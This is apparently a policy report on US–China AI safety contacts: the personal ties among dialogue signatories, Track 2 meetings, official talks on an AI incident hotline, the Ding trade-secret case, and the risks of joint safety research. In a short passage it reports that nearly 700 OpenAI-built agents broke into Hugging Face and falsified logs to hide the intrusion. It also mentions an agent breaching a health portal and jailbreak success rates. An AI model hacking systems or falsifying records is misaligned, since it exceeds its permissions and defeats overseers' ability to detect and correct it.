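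Even a clear difference would have two possible explanations. Their years in America may have given these scientists friends whom they later invited, or who invited them. Or those years may have made them eminent, which led organisers to invite them. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, so the organisers of any dialogue about AI would want him even if he knew nobody in California. Which explanation is right matters in a crisis. If exchange mainly makes scientists eminent, Chinese universities can increasingly do that themselves, but they cannot so easily give scientists long-standing friendships in America.

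Very few people moved in the other direction. Excluding the Safe AI Forum's own staff, ten signatories list posts at American universities, companies or non-profits. One of them, Dawn Song of Berkeley, took her first degree at Tsinghua, but she grew up in China, so she is another example of a Chinese scientist going to America. None of the other nine is known for having studied or worked in China. At least one member of the Brookings group, Ryan Hass, spent years there as a diplomat at the US embassy in Beijing. Americans with a background in China seem to join these talks as China specialists, while Chinese people with a background in America often join as scientists.

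### Four careers

Andrew Yao was born in Shanghai in 1946 and grew up in Taiwan. He earned doctorates in physics at Harvard in 1972 and in computer science at Illinois in 1975, then taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. His career is the best support for the hypothesis, because he had shared a department with two of the American-based scientists who signed the first statement. Russell was a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1980s while Yao was a professor there, and Ed Felten taught alongside Yao at Princeton for about a decade. There is no public account of whether either acquaintance led to the dialogue, but the years at Princeton would presumably help Yao judge quickly whether Felten was telling the truth.

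Zhang Ya-Qin, born in 1966, finished a doctorate at George Washington University in 1989 and worked in American industrial laboratories for ten years. He went to Beijing in 1999 to join a new Microsoft laboratory, later became president of the Chinese search company Baidu, and now works at Tsinghua. His institute describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026), a title for scientists who are not Chinese citizens. So at least one of the "Chinese" participants in IDAIS works in China but is not a Chinese citizen.

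Xue Lan, born in 1959, studied public policy and engineering at Carnegie Mellon, where he received his doctorate in 1991. He taught in Washington until 1996, when he returned to Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues call him an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He therefore meets two of the requirements for a useful contact, since he knows how Americans talk and officials in China listen to him. His field is policy, however, and he could not diagnose a faulty model himself.

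Fu Ying, by contrast, made her contacts through diplomacy. Born in 1953, she spent her career in the foreign service and was ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines. Fu recalls that in November 2019 she joined a panel on AI in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, who had asked to take part, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A former vice minister can meet prominent Americans through her office, without having shared a laboratory with them, and they have an obvious reason to want to meet her.

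### Routes that did not run through an American campus

Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, which opened in 1998, connects more of the signatories than any American university does. Li Hang, Wang Zhongyuan and both Zhangs worked there at some point. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, was among the chief executives who met the visiting scientists at the Beijing dialogue in 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Li Hang spent a decade working for Americans without living in the United States. Counting him, eight of the 17 had lived in America or worked for an American company.

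This kind of exchange hardly appears in student and visa figures. It depended on American companies being willing to do advanced research in China and on Chinese engineers being free to work for them, and both governments have since made that harder.

Britain was another meeting place. The first dialogue took place there, and two of its signatories, Fynn Heide and Elizabeth Seger, worked at the Oxford centre Tse had been affiliated with. Heide went on to run the Safe AI Forum. Lu Chaochao and Yang Yaodong, two of the younger Chinese signatories, did their doctorates at Cambridge and University College London.

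Zeng Yi is the clearest example of a regular participant with no known American training. He served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, briefed the Security Council on AI's risks and signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he launched an international research network with one of his closest foreign partners, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge in Britain (AIR Net, 2025). Someone in Zeng's position can get to know Americans at meetings in third countries. But the United Nations invites very few people and is unlikely to invite a young engineer at DeepSeek.

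Institutions can also introduce people who have no history together. In July 2019, Tsinghua's CISS, the Los Angeles-based Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, jointly supported a forum in Beijing with a focus on AI (Berggruen Institute, 2019). Three months later, they and Brookings held the first round of the security dialogue, also in Beijing, so three of the four partners had already worked together. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) reports that the second round was in Munich in February 2020 and that the pandemic moved the third online. Fu had once been ambassador to Australia, which might explain Minderoo's involvement.

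This route suits diplomats and think tanks better than engineers. China-US Focus complains that most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts. The Brookings group does not publish a full list of members for every round, so there is no good way to count how many come from each profession. If China-US Focus is right, though, where someone did a computer science doctorate is irrelevant for many participants.

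### Ties made at the table

Organisers of both main dialogues have kept inviting the same people. Eight of the 13 China-based signatories of the Beijing statement in March 2024 signed again in Venice that September, as did four of the five signatories who now work at American institutions. That makes 32 US–China pairs who probably spent several days together twice within six months, not counting anyone who attended without signing.

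The Brookings dialogue has run for longer. Kahl said it had brought together "consistent teams" from the two countries through two presidencies (Brookings, 2025). Members of both delegations have also written together, for instance in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Hass says progress over the seven years has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. Someone judging the dialogue after a bad round might have closed it, and the two sides would have lost relationships that had taken years to build.

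Contacts made at one meeting have led to further contacts. In June 2024 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement with Yao and Zeng, appeared on a panel at a conference in Beijing. Singer and colleagues report that several Chinese panellists responded to his comments with enthusiasm for a Chinese AI safety institute, and treat this response as an early sign of what became CnAISDA. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes how Heide took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua for a seminar in March 2026.

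The first round of the Brookings dialogue came almost a year after the China Initiative began in 2018, and IDAIS and CnAISDA are younger still. So the restrictions did not prevent new circles from forming. But their founders were mostly people who already had foreign connections. Both Chinese founders of IDAIS had long American careers, and Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to an "internationally connected group". Attendees may be able to get to know each other through dialogues instead of shared training, but setting up the dialogues may still depend on people who have trained together.

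The evidence doesn't support the hypothesis much further than this. It would be much stronger if organisers published how they chose participants, or if someone asked the seventeen signatories who had introduced them.

### A delay of ten years, or thirty

The Chinese signatories with the strongest American ties are mostly old. Yao is nearly 80 and Xue is in his late sixties. Four of the 17 earned American doctorates between 1975 and 1993, and they signed their first IDAIS statement 48, 34, 33 and 31 years after finishing. Their presence today reflects American openness in the 1970s and 1980s and can't show what effect Proclamation 10043 has had.

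If the same gaps applied today, the harm from current restrictions would not appear for decades. A Chinese student who was refused a visa in 2020 might otherwise have finished a doctorate around 2026 and, after a gap of 31 to 34 years, signed a first statement between 2057 and 2060.

But this greatly overstates the delay, because nobody could sign an IDAIS statement until IDAIS existed. A better measure is how long these people took to reach positions where they would have been useful contacts. Zhang Ya-Qin was running Microsoft's Beijing laboratory 11 years after his doctorate. Edward Tian, who had studied at Texas Tech and founded an internet company in Texas, headed a state-backed Chinese telecoms company six years after his doctorate. At that pace, the missing graduates of 2026 would begin to matter between 2032 and 2037.

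AI companies promote people faster. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI four years after his doctorate, and He Tianxing, who took his doctorate at MIT in the early 2020s, signed the Venice statement in 2024. Losses may therefore appear around 2030 among engineers who understand the newest models, and much later among advisers with the standing of Yao or Xue. The number of Chinese students in America has fallen, as described earlier, but is still far from zero, so the next generation will have some American ties, though fewer.

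The younger signatories give a rough idea of who might come next. Among them, Tian Tian studied at Tsinghua, Lu and Yang Yaodong in Britain, and He in America. The group is too small to show a trend, and Lu and Yang had probably chosen Britain before the restrictions could affect them. Yao's institute now employs He, which suggests another way to pass on contacts. An older scientist with American friends can bring younger colleagues to a meeting and introduce them. Frequent introductions would reduce the loss, but they have to happen while people like Yao still attend.

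Some people could also meet in China. Xue is dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua that takes about 80% of its students from abroad, according to Singer and colleagues. An American who spends a year there may leave with Chinese friends who later advise ministers. The programme is less likely to lead to friendships between engineers, since it trains future leaders in general rather than AI researchers.

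Restrictions can disrupt existing ties without such a delay. Five of the 17 signatories signed as current or former leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence or the AI company Zhipu. The United States put both organizations on its Entity List within a year of the last signature.

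## Which AI safety contacts have gone on under the restrictions?

The main unofficial dialogues on AI safety have continued despite the restrictions, even during the two years when the American and Chinese governments held no talks about AI risks. Official talks resumed in September 2026 and led to a plan for an emergency channel between the two governments. It is less clear whether either kind of contact reaches the engineers who understand the newest systems.

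### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, treats this agreement as a result of the Geneva talks and says the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks in the following two years.

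The restrictions on scientists probably had little to do with this gap. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours, and the United States refused to sign the joint declaration at the Paris AI summit the next month. Chinese experts were asking for talks by early 2026. At Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, and at the Munich Security Conference, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

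Trump and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue when Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. The first round was part of a trade meeting in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, the Taiwanese news site udn reports.

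Trade negotiators now run the AI dialogue that foreign policy officials ran in 2024. They meet often, and both presidents follow their work closely, which should help the dialogue continue. But a breakdown over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

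At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry's account still used "AI" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

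Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, that time was very short at the September talks and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. Bessent's plans partly overlapped with these proposals, but on 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

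Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the account of Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the meeting contains the military agreement. If both sides stand by it, it goes well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But nobody has defined a major military action, and without a text either government could later deny having agreed.

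The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. udn reported that both governments had confirmed the date and discussed the agenda and participants several times, online and in person. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month, so the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen had apparently not counted as the round. It is unclear whether the round took place, who attended or what they agreed.

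### Unofficial meetings

The table lists some of the better-known unofficial meetings since 2023. Most of the entries come from Yaqi Li's essay in China Focus. The table is far from complete, since Concordia AI has counted twelve Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West.

| Date | Place | Format | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since October 2019 | Beijing, Munich, online and elsewhere | Brookings–Tsinghua Track 2 dialogue | Security specialists, former officials and some technical experts, nearly 40 in all |
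| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | First International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Senior AI scientists from China and the West |
| March 2024 | Beijing | Second IDAIS, with a statement on five "red lines" | Senior scientists, Chinese company leaders |
| September 2024 | Venice | Third IDAIS | Senior scientists and policy experts |
| April 2025 | Singapore | Conference hosted by the Singaporean government | Researchers; 88 people from 11 countries signed the resulting research agenda |
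| July 2025 | Shanghai | Fourth IDAIS, on AI deception | Senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao |
| 10 March 2026 | Fudan University, Shanghai | Workshop comparing national rules for advanced AI | Safe AI Forum researchers and Chinese scholars |
| March 2026 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | Seminar at Yao's college | A delegation led by Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum, and Tsinghua researchers |
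| April 2026 | London | Fifth IDAIS | Senior scientists |

Six of these meetings, as well as the Brookings rounds, took place between the Geneva talks and the resumption of official dialogue. People therefore went on talking after their governments had stopped, which is what supporters of unofficial contacts hope for. Whether these contacts helped to bring the governments back together is harder to show. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a regular in these dialogues, proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents on 12 May 2026, according to AI Safety in China, and the presidents agreed to set one up four months later. But many other people had suggested a hotline, which is an obvious idea after a year of AI accidents.

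None of the eight meetings with a specific date took place in the United States. Four were in China, and four were in Britain, Italy or Singapore. Organisers may have been avoiding the need for American visas, but there are more ordinary explanations. For instance, IDAIS started in Britain, and Chinese institutes co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. Holding the meetings elsewhere meant that they did not give Chinese scientists a chance to visit American laboratories.

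### Why the private dialogues survived

Li makes the strongest case that contacts have been resilient, arguing in China Focus that US–China cooperation on AI governance research intensified after Trump returned to office, even though cooperation on policy had broken down. By research cooperation he means that people from both countries jointly produce technical findings, risk assessments and a shared vocabulary, which they can do without a treaty or a government budget. For example, the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI published joint work on AI risks in August 2024 and March 2025, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group updated its glossary in January 2026.

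Li attributes the survival of these meetings in large part to private money. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation pay for the Brookings dialogue, and donors such as Open Philanthropy support similar work, so a hostile government cannot end the meetings by cutting a budget. Li contrasts this with US–China cooperation on climate change, which depended on presidents' support and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. Privately funded meetings still depend on government permission, though, because a Chinese engineer needs approval to leave China even if a foundation pays for the trip.

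Li also points to countries such as Singapore, which both sides accept as hosts. The small size of these dialogues probably helps too. Organisers can plan around each person's visa and travel approval, so a group of forty can keep meeting while student numbers fall by tens of thousands. But losing two or three people matters much more in such a small group.

He offers three further reasons why cooperation on AI research has lasted better than cooperation on climate, public health or arms control. One is that the risks are shared, since a misaligned system built in San Francisco could harm people in Shanghai. As the two countries' models become equally capable, both countries also face the same kinds of failure. Shared risk is a good reason to cooperate, but it cannot explain why cooperation on AI has lasted better than cooperation on climate, because carbon emissions also harm people everywhere.

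The lack of an established international scientific body for AI explains the difference better. Climate scientists have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments have had few sources for assessments of AI risks, so private researchers have done that work. That may be changing, because the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, now serves some of the same purposes. If it becomes established, scientists from both countries could meet while writing it, and the private dialogues might seem less necessary.

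Li's last reason is that people in the field know each other from earlier jobs, so relationships would survive the loss of any one dialogue. His main example is Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, whose former staff and affiliates now work at think tanks, AI companies and the British government's AI institute. Of the five he names, only Brian Tse of Concordia AI works in China. A lost contact in Beijing would therefore be much harder to replace through this network than one in Washington or London.

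The word "intensified" is also hard to justify from the best-known series, IDAIS. Its five meetings were about five, six, ten and nine months apart, so they became less frequent after 2024. New events such as the Singapore conference may have made up for this, but Li does not compare the total number of contacts before and after Trump's return. Dialogues that closed quietly are also easier to overlook than those that survived. The private dialogues have clearly continued, but whether they have grown is uncertain.

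Some of Li's argument is already out of date. He wrote that the two governments had no framework for cooperating on AI and might not get one under Trump, but the September agreement has since created the beginnings of one. The restrictions have also changed. The latest meeting in the table took place in April 2026, before Bloomberg reported that selected staff at private Chinese AI companies needed approval to travel, so the dialogues' survival until then is weak evidence of how well they will hold up under the newer rules.

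An October article by Yuyuan Tantian is slight evidence that people involved in these contacts were still active after China's new exit rules took effect in September. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed leading participants in Track 2 talks and organisations that act as go-betweens for the two countries, and concluded that the prospects for cooperation were better than a few months earlier. However, it is a state-linked account and had reason to sound optimistic shortly after a summit.

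### Who may be missing from the table

The number of dialogues could stay the same while the people in them become less useful in an emergency. Chinese agencies reportedly restrict people according to their importance to the country, so the engineer who trained a company's newest model is more likely to need approval than a professor who studies AI policy. If only the professor attends, the organisers can still report a successful meeting, but the other participants will not have met the engineer they would need to ask if that model later attacked a power grid.

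Chinese company leaders took part in IDAIS before these controls spread. The signatories in 2023 and 2024 included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, who led research at ByteDance. Li's essay names no company engineers at the 2025 and 2026 meetings, but it names very few participants at all, so it cannot show that company staff stopped coming. Full lists of participants from before and after the new travel rules would be a much better test.

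Restrictions cannot fully explain the shortage of engineers at these meetings. American regulars such as Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark are also professors, even though they need no permission to travel. The complaint that Track 2 dialogues on AI attract mostly foreign policy and military specialists is about the choice of participants. Companies have their own reasons to keep engineers away from meetings with competitors, and a few days for a trip abroad are hard to spare for someone finishing a new model.

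Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are on American lists. Their people may still attend dialogues, but Americans need a licence to give them confidential technology there. BAAI researchers helped to launch CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, weeks before the United States listed BAAI. An American who wants a confidential technical discussion with the association therefore has to consider whether anyone from BAAI will be present.

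Meetings in China avoid some of these problems. An engineer at DeepSeek or Alibaba can take a train to Shanghai without a visa or an exit permit, although the company may still want to approve any conversation with foreigners. The Fudan and Tsinghua meetings of March 2026 are therefore a promising model if Americans are willing to travel to them, but American engineers whose employers have banned trips to China still cannot attend.

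Losing contact with Chinese company engineers would also matter less for models whose weights are public. Several leading Chinese companies release their models' weights, so American researchers can run and test those models themselves. They would still need Chinese engineers to explain an unreleased model, or how a company had connected a released one to other systems. Chinese researchers depend more on talking to their American counterparts, because most leading American models are closed.

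Li claims that the scientists at IDAIS meetings also advise their governments. This is more plausible for the Chinese participants, such as Xue Lan, than for the Americans, who by Li's account rarely mix with the people who brief Congress. A message from an IDAIS meeting that easily reaches officials in Beijing may therefore not reach anyone with influence in Washington.

### Refusals and cancelled trips

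Li's essay does not describe any case in which a government stopped someone from attending an AI safety dialogue. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because he set out to explain the contacts that had survived. A Chinese engineer who is refused permission also has little reason to publicise it. They can tell the organisers that they are busy, and nobody outside the company will know about the refusal.

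The best-documented cases of blocked travel involve the Chinese foreign policy scholars who lost their American visas and the founders of Manus. None of these cases concerned a safety dialogue. They show that both governments can stop the kind of people who attend such dialogues from travelling, but not how often they have done so.

### Could an official channel replace private ties?

An official channel has some advantages over private friendships. Officials can speak for their governments, and a Chinese engineer whom Beijing has authorised to answer questions need not fear prosecution for doing so. The channel might therefore make up for lost private ties when the task is to deliver a warning or a denial. It is less clear that it could replace them when someone has to explain what a model is doing.

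The two governments have published very little about how it would work. Their statements do not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Analysts interviewed by VOA disagree about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's test would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's might not have if nobody was harmed.

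If the threshold were low enough that the two sides used the channel for small incidents several times a year, the people at each end would get to know each other and learn what a normal explanation sounds like. With a high threshold, their first conversation might be about a disaster. But both sides could start to ignore the channel if they got frequent alerts about harmless events, and companies would object to having every mistake reported to a foreign government.

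Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The US government cannot warn China's about an escaped AI agent if the company responsible has not reported it. It is uncertain whether Trump would support such a rule, since he said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

Even prompt reporting would not help if the company did not know what had happened. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company and Beijing had called on 14 July, an American official could have honestly but wrongly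 denied any American involvement.

A friend at OpenAI would not have known the answer that day either, but an engineer there might have known that the company was running agents on hacking exercises that week, and could have suggested checking them. An official channel could do the same only if someone on duty knew which questions to ask and which engineers to call. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, supports a hotline but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack.

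Triolo therefore thinks the channel will probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The obvious American host is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. China's nearest equivalent is CnAISDA, which did not appear to have any staff of its own in mid-2025. But its members include two research institutes with direct government ties, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development, and either could probably lend staff to the channel.

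Li suggests that both governments recruit from the Track 2 community. He gives the example of Jade Leung, who worked at the Oxford centre and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute, taking her professional relationships with her. Similar hires in Washington and Beijing would bring some private ties into the official channel. But Americans with many Chinese friends may be hard to appoint for the same reasons they are hard to consult.

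Joining the channel could weaken a Chinese engineer's ties to American contacts. The engineer might gain access to state secrets, and would then need official approval to go abroad, even for some time after leaving the job. The person best placed to use American contacts in an emergency could therefore find it harder to attend the meetings that keep those contacts up to date. Beijing could prevent this by approving the channel's staff for regular trips, but it has not announced any such arrangement.

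Secrecy will also limit what the two sides tell each other. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how they protect sensitive information. To explain why an agent escaped, an engineer may have to describe the company's security and how it trained the model, information that would be valuable to a competitor or an attacker. If either side suspects the other of using alerts to gather intelligence, it will probably send short warnings with no explanation.

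Regular technical exchanges would build working relationships better than waiting for accidents. Bessent's proposal to compare methods for testing models could bring the same specialists together several times a year. Xiao has suggested technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises based on imagined incidents, which would give the channel's staff practice working together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants the two countries to share testing methods and incident reports, according to AI Safety in China. She warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating scientific exchange and the movement of researchers as security threats.

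Most American analysts expect less than this for now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Participants in private dialogues have discussed this since 2019, so in the near term the official talks may mostly repeat those discussions, but between people who can act on what they hear.

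## Are the restrictions worth their cost, and could safety work be exempted?

Supporters of the American restrictions argue that open exchange helps China acquire American technology and strengthen its armed forces, and that this justifies losing some scientific contact. Critics think the broader measures cause the United States to lose more talent and knowledge than they protect. An exemption for AI safety work might satisfy both groups, but only if it covered people who would be useful in an emergency without exposing the secrets the restrictions protect.

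### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known case of stolen American AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. Prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. The files described the hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models. In 2023 he founded a company in China called Zhisuan, which circulated a document saying it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors also said an intern used his ID card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China promoting the company.

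In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, because they required proof that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, prosecutors had accused him of ties to Chinese companies rather than to the state. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme in 2023, but the judge was ruling on what he knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023.

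The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to about a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

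Ding's case supports the claim that someone who arrives through ordinary exchange can later take valuable AI secrets for a Chinese company, whether or not Beijing asked for them. But most restrictions on scientific exchange would not have stopped him. He arrived ten years before Proclamation 10043, and the deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents. A visa policy strict enough to keep him out in 2010 would probably have kept out many of the Chinese researchers who now work at American AI companies. Tighter limits on copying files would have been a more direct remedy. Supporters of broader rules can reply that prosecution came too late to recover the files, and that companies may have missed other thieves.

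The American response to the theft has also affected people who did not work at Google. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese venture firm MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, which MiraclePlus denies. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* notes that MiraclePlus's founder, Lu Qi, is a former Microsoft executive. In 2018 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, recruited him to help set up a Chinese branch of the American start-up programme Y Combinator. Someone with Lu's connections in both countries could be valuable in an AI emergency, but the sanctions on his firm may make Americans reluctant to call him.

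### Research with military-linked universities

Congressional investigators are at least as worried about open research as about theft. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) argued that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting open, federally funded research to gain technological supremacy and military advantage. The committee's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) identified more than 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners, about 800 of which involved Chinese defence organisations. Many of the partners were already on American blacklists, according to The Independent's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025).

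The committee put funding for this research at over $2.5 billion. That is about $1.8 million a paper, so the sum probably covers whole projects, not just the work with Chinese partners. Still, it is hard to see why the Pentagon should pay for any research with a rival's weapons institutes, and a grant condition is a fairly precise way to stop that funding.

In August 2026 two House committees identified 140 papers that Harvard researchers had written with colleagues at Chinese universities, including one of the "seven sons of national defence". *House committees detail Harvard ties with Chinese entities* (Fredly, 2026) gives the example of a 2023 paper on magnetic materials with an author from China's National University of Defense Technology. Harvard researchers publish thousands of papers a year, so 140 is a small share, though one paper could matter a great deal if it solved a military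 problem.

The Chinese military can read a published paper whether or not a Chinese scientist helped write it. The argument against joint work is therefore mainly about what co-authors learn before publication and what never appears in print, such as which experiments failed and how to operate the equipment. This knowledge can be valuable, but counting papers cannot show how much of it reached China or whether it improved any weapon. The committee has gone further, claiming that American funding enabled major Chinese advances in AI, robotics and nuclear technology. This is hard to test because China was investing heavily in these fields anyway.

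The committee now wants Congress to pass the SIRA Act, which would restrict federally funded research with organisations on US government blacklists. Export law currently allows an American professor to use federal money to write a safety paper with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), but the act could prevent this if it covers the Entity List, which includes BAAI.

### What the restrictions cost

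Critics argue that restrictions can drive talented scientists to the country the restrictions are meant to hold back. The classic example is Qian Xuesen, a Caltech rocket scientist. American officials withdrew his security clearance in 1950, and after he left for China in 1955 he led the development of Chinese missiles. Supporters can answer that few leading AI researchers have left for China, since 87 of the 100 in the Carnegie Endowment's sample were still at American institutions in 2025. But the greater loss may be students who never came, who are much harder to count.

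The two sides also disagree about what past investigations have found. Critics cite the China Initiative, which found little espionage at universities. The House committee responded in October 2026 by releasing over 700 pages of records from the National Science Foundation's inspector general. ANI's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act* reports that the records describe undisclosed Chinese posts and payments, some spanning several years and several grants, and that the committee says some violations were too serious to dismiss as paperwork errors. The committee may well be right, but the records come from investigations of individual cases. They are better evidence that such investigations can find wrongdoing than that the government needs broader rules.

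A third possible drawback is that Americans will know less about Chinese AI. Supporters of the restrictions can point out that the US government has tested Chinese models itself. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay republished by QOSHE, cites government research on a version of DeepSeek's R1 model. Standard methods of getting around safeguards produced harmful answers from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. Those tests required no contacts at DeepSeek, but they cannot show what the company is building next or how its engineers would respond if a new model escaped their control.

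Whether a broad rule is worth its cost depends heavily on how many honest people it turns away for each thief. Suppose a visa rule turned away 1,000 researchers, one of whom would have stolen secrets, while each of the others would have contributed $1 million to the United States over a career. The rule would be worthwhile only if the theft would have cost more than $999 million. A theft that helped a rival build dangerous weapons could cost far more, but other thefts may do less harm. Ding's lawyers, for example, say that Zhisuan is defunct. Nobody knows the real ratio of thieves to honest researchers, which is one reason the dispute has lasted so long.

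American restrictions may also provoke Chinese ones. According to Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. move to sanction Chinese research institutions* (2026), China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese research institutions after the Pentagon blacklisted more of them in July 2026. The ministry used the same words after the sanctions over Ding's company. It did not specify the measures in either case. If they included further limits on Chinese researchers, both countries' rules would reduce the number of people free to talk.

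### Could safety research help a rival?

AI safety research can itself give useful knowledge to a rival, which is the main objection to exempting it. For instance, developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It makes the models safer, but it also makes them more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks:

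- **Faster progress everywhere:** joint work could advance the most powerful AI systems, including their dangerous abilities.
- **Help for the rival:** the country that is behind could gain more than the leader.
- **Exposed secrets:** a study of AI cyberattacks, for example, might require details of a country's own computer networks.
- **Sabotage:** a partner could hide a backdoor, meaning a secret way into a system, in jointly written software.

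They considered each risk in turn for four areas of research. The table condenses their judgements.

| Area | Faster progress | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely for most methods | Often avoidable | Possible, especially with hardware | Possible backdoors |
| Shared protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the topic | No direct access to AI systems |
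| Shared infrastructure | Possible | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Yes, for some techniques | Yes, on subjects such as cyberattacks | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint tests |

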